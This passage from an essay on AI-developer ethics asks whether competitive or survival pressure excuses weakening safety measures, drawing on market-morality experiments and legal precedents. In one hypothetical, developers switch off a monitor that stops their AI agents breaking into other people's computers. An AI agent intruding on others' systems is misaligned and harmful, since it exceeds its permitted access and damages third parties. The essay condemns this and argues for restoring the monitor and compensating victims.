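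The result suggests that many people do things in a market that they would refuse to do alone. But it is weaker evidence about competition than about trade, because most of the increase appeared with a single buyer and a single seller. In 2023, Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir pointed out that people in the markets had repeated chances to trade, whereas those who decided alone chose only once. After running a replication, they attributed the decline to repetition rather than to the market. If they are right, a developer should worry about making the same compromise with every new model.

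Christoph Huber, Anna Dreber and colleagues (2023) studied how much the measured effect of competition on moral behaviour depends on the design of the experiment. They invited research teams to propose designs, received 95, randomly chose 45, and divided 18,123 online participants among them. On average, competition made behaviour worse by a little under a tenth of a standard deviation. If you picked one person at random from the competitive groups and one from the non-competitive groups, the competitor would behave worse about 52 times in 100.

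By a standard conversion, Falk and Szech's result for one buyer and one seller is about seven times as large as the effect Huber and colleagues found. The smaller effect would have raised the share of people who let the mouse die from 46% to only about 50%. The results also varied a lot between designs, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on any one experiment, including the one with the mice.

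The pooled estimate has limits too. The teams defined competition and immoral behaviour differently, and the online participants played for small sums. Competition may affect executives much more strongly, since they could lose a company they have spent years building. But the experiments do not show that competition overwhelms people's judgement, which a developer would have to establish to use it as a full excuse.

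### When survival can justify

The best case for treating survival as a justification concerns a company that other people depend on. Suppose a nearly bankrupt developer runs a service that protects hospitals from cyberattacks, and no other company could replace it within six months. The developer can stay open only by postponing an outside audit of a minor product. Postponing the audit would cause an expected 0.1 deaths, while closing the service would cause an expected 20.

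Postponing the audit seems right. Unlike Dudley and Stephens, the developer isn't choosing a particular victim, and many of the people it puts at slightly greater risk also rely on the hospitals. Postponing might be right even if every rival had behaved perfectly and the developer was failing because of its own bad investments. Protecting patients justifies the delay, and the company's survival matters only as a means to that.

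Jobs and savings can also justify small sacrifices of safety. If a developer could save a thousand jobs by publishing a routine report two weeks late, it should probably do so. This justification fails when the safeguard prevents a catastrophe, since people usually recover from losing a job. It is also doubtful when the developer's claim to protect others rests on a prediction that its rivals would build AI more dangerously, because Coleridge's question about who is to judge applies to that prediction too.

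Someone who acts justifiably can still owe compensation for the harm they cause. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, an American case from 1910, a ship's crew kept it tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the waves drove it against the dock. The court thought the crew had acted prudently but ordered the shipowner to pay 500 dollars for the damage. By the same reasoning, a developer that saves itself by exposing others to risk should compensate anyone it injures. But it can't compensate the dead, and a company close to bankruptcy may be unable to pay anyone. A developer's survival can therefore justify risking repairable damage much more easily than risking mass death.

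### What an excused developer still owes

Suppose a developer has an excuse for weakening safety but no justification. Its largest customer was about to leave, so its executives panicked and switched off the monitor that stops its AI agents from breaking into other people's computers. We might blame them less than executives who did it just to raise profits. But the monitor should still be on, and the developer should restore it as soon as the panic is over.

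It should also tell the people it exposed, including any whose systems the agents entered, what it switched off and for how long, so that they can check their own systems. A vague statement about a difficult competitive environment would not be enough. The company should also pay for the damage. Its employees may refuse to help keep the monitor off, and SB 53 protects employees responsible for handling safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities.

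The duty to escape the pressure is harder, because it applies before the next crisis. The developer could keep a cash reserve, refuse contracts with penalties for delaying an unsafe release, and require its board to approve switching off any safeguard. It could also press for a law requiring its rivals to keep their monitors on. If it does none of this and the same thing happens a year later, it will have much less excuse, because it will have had a year to prepare.
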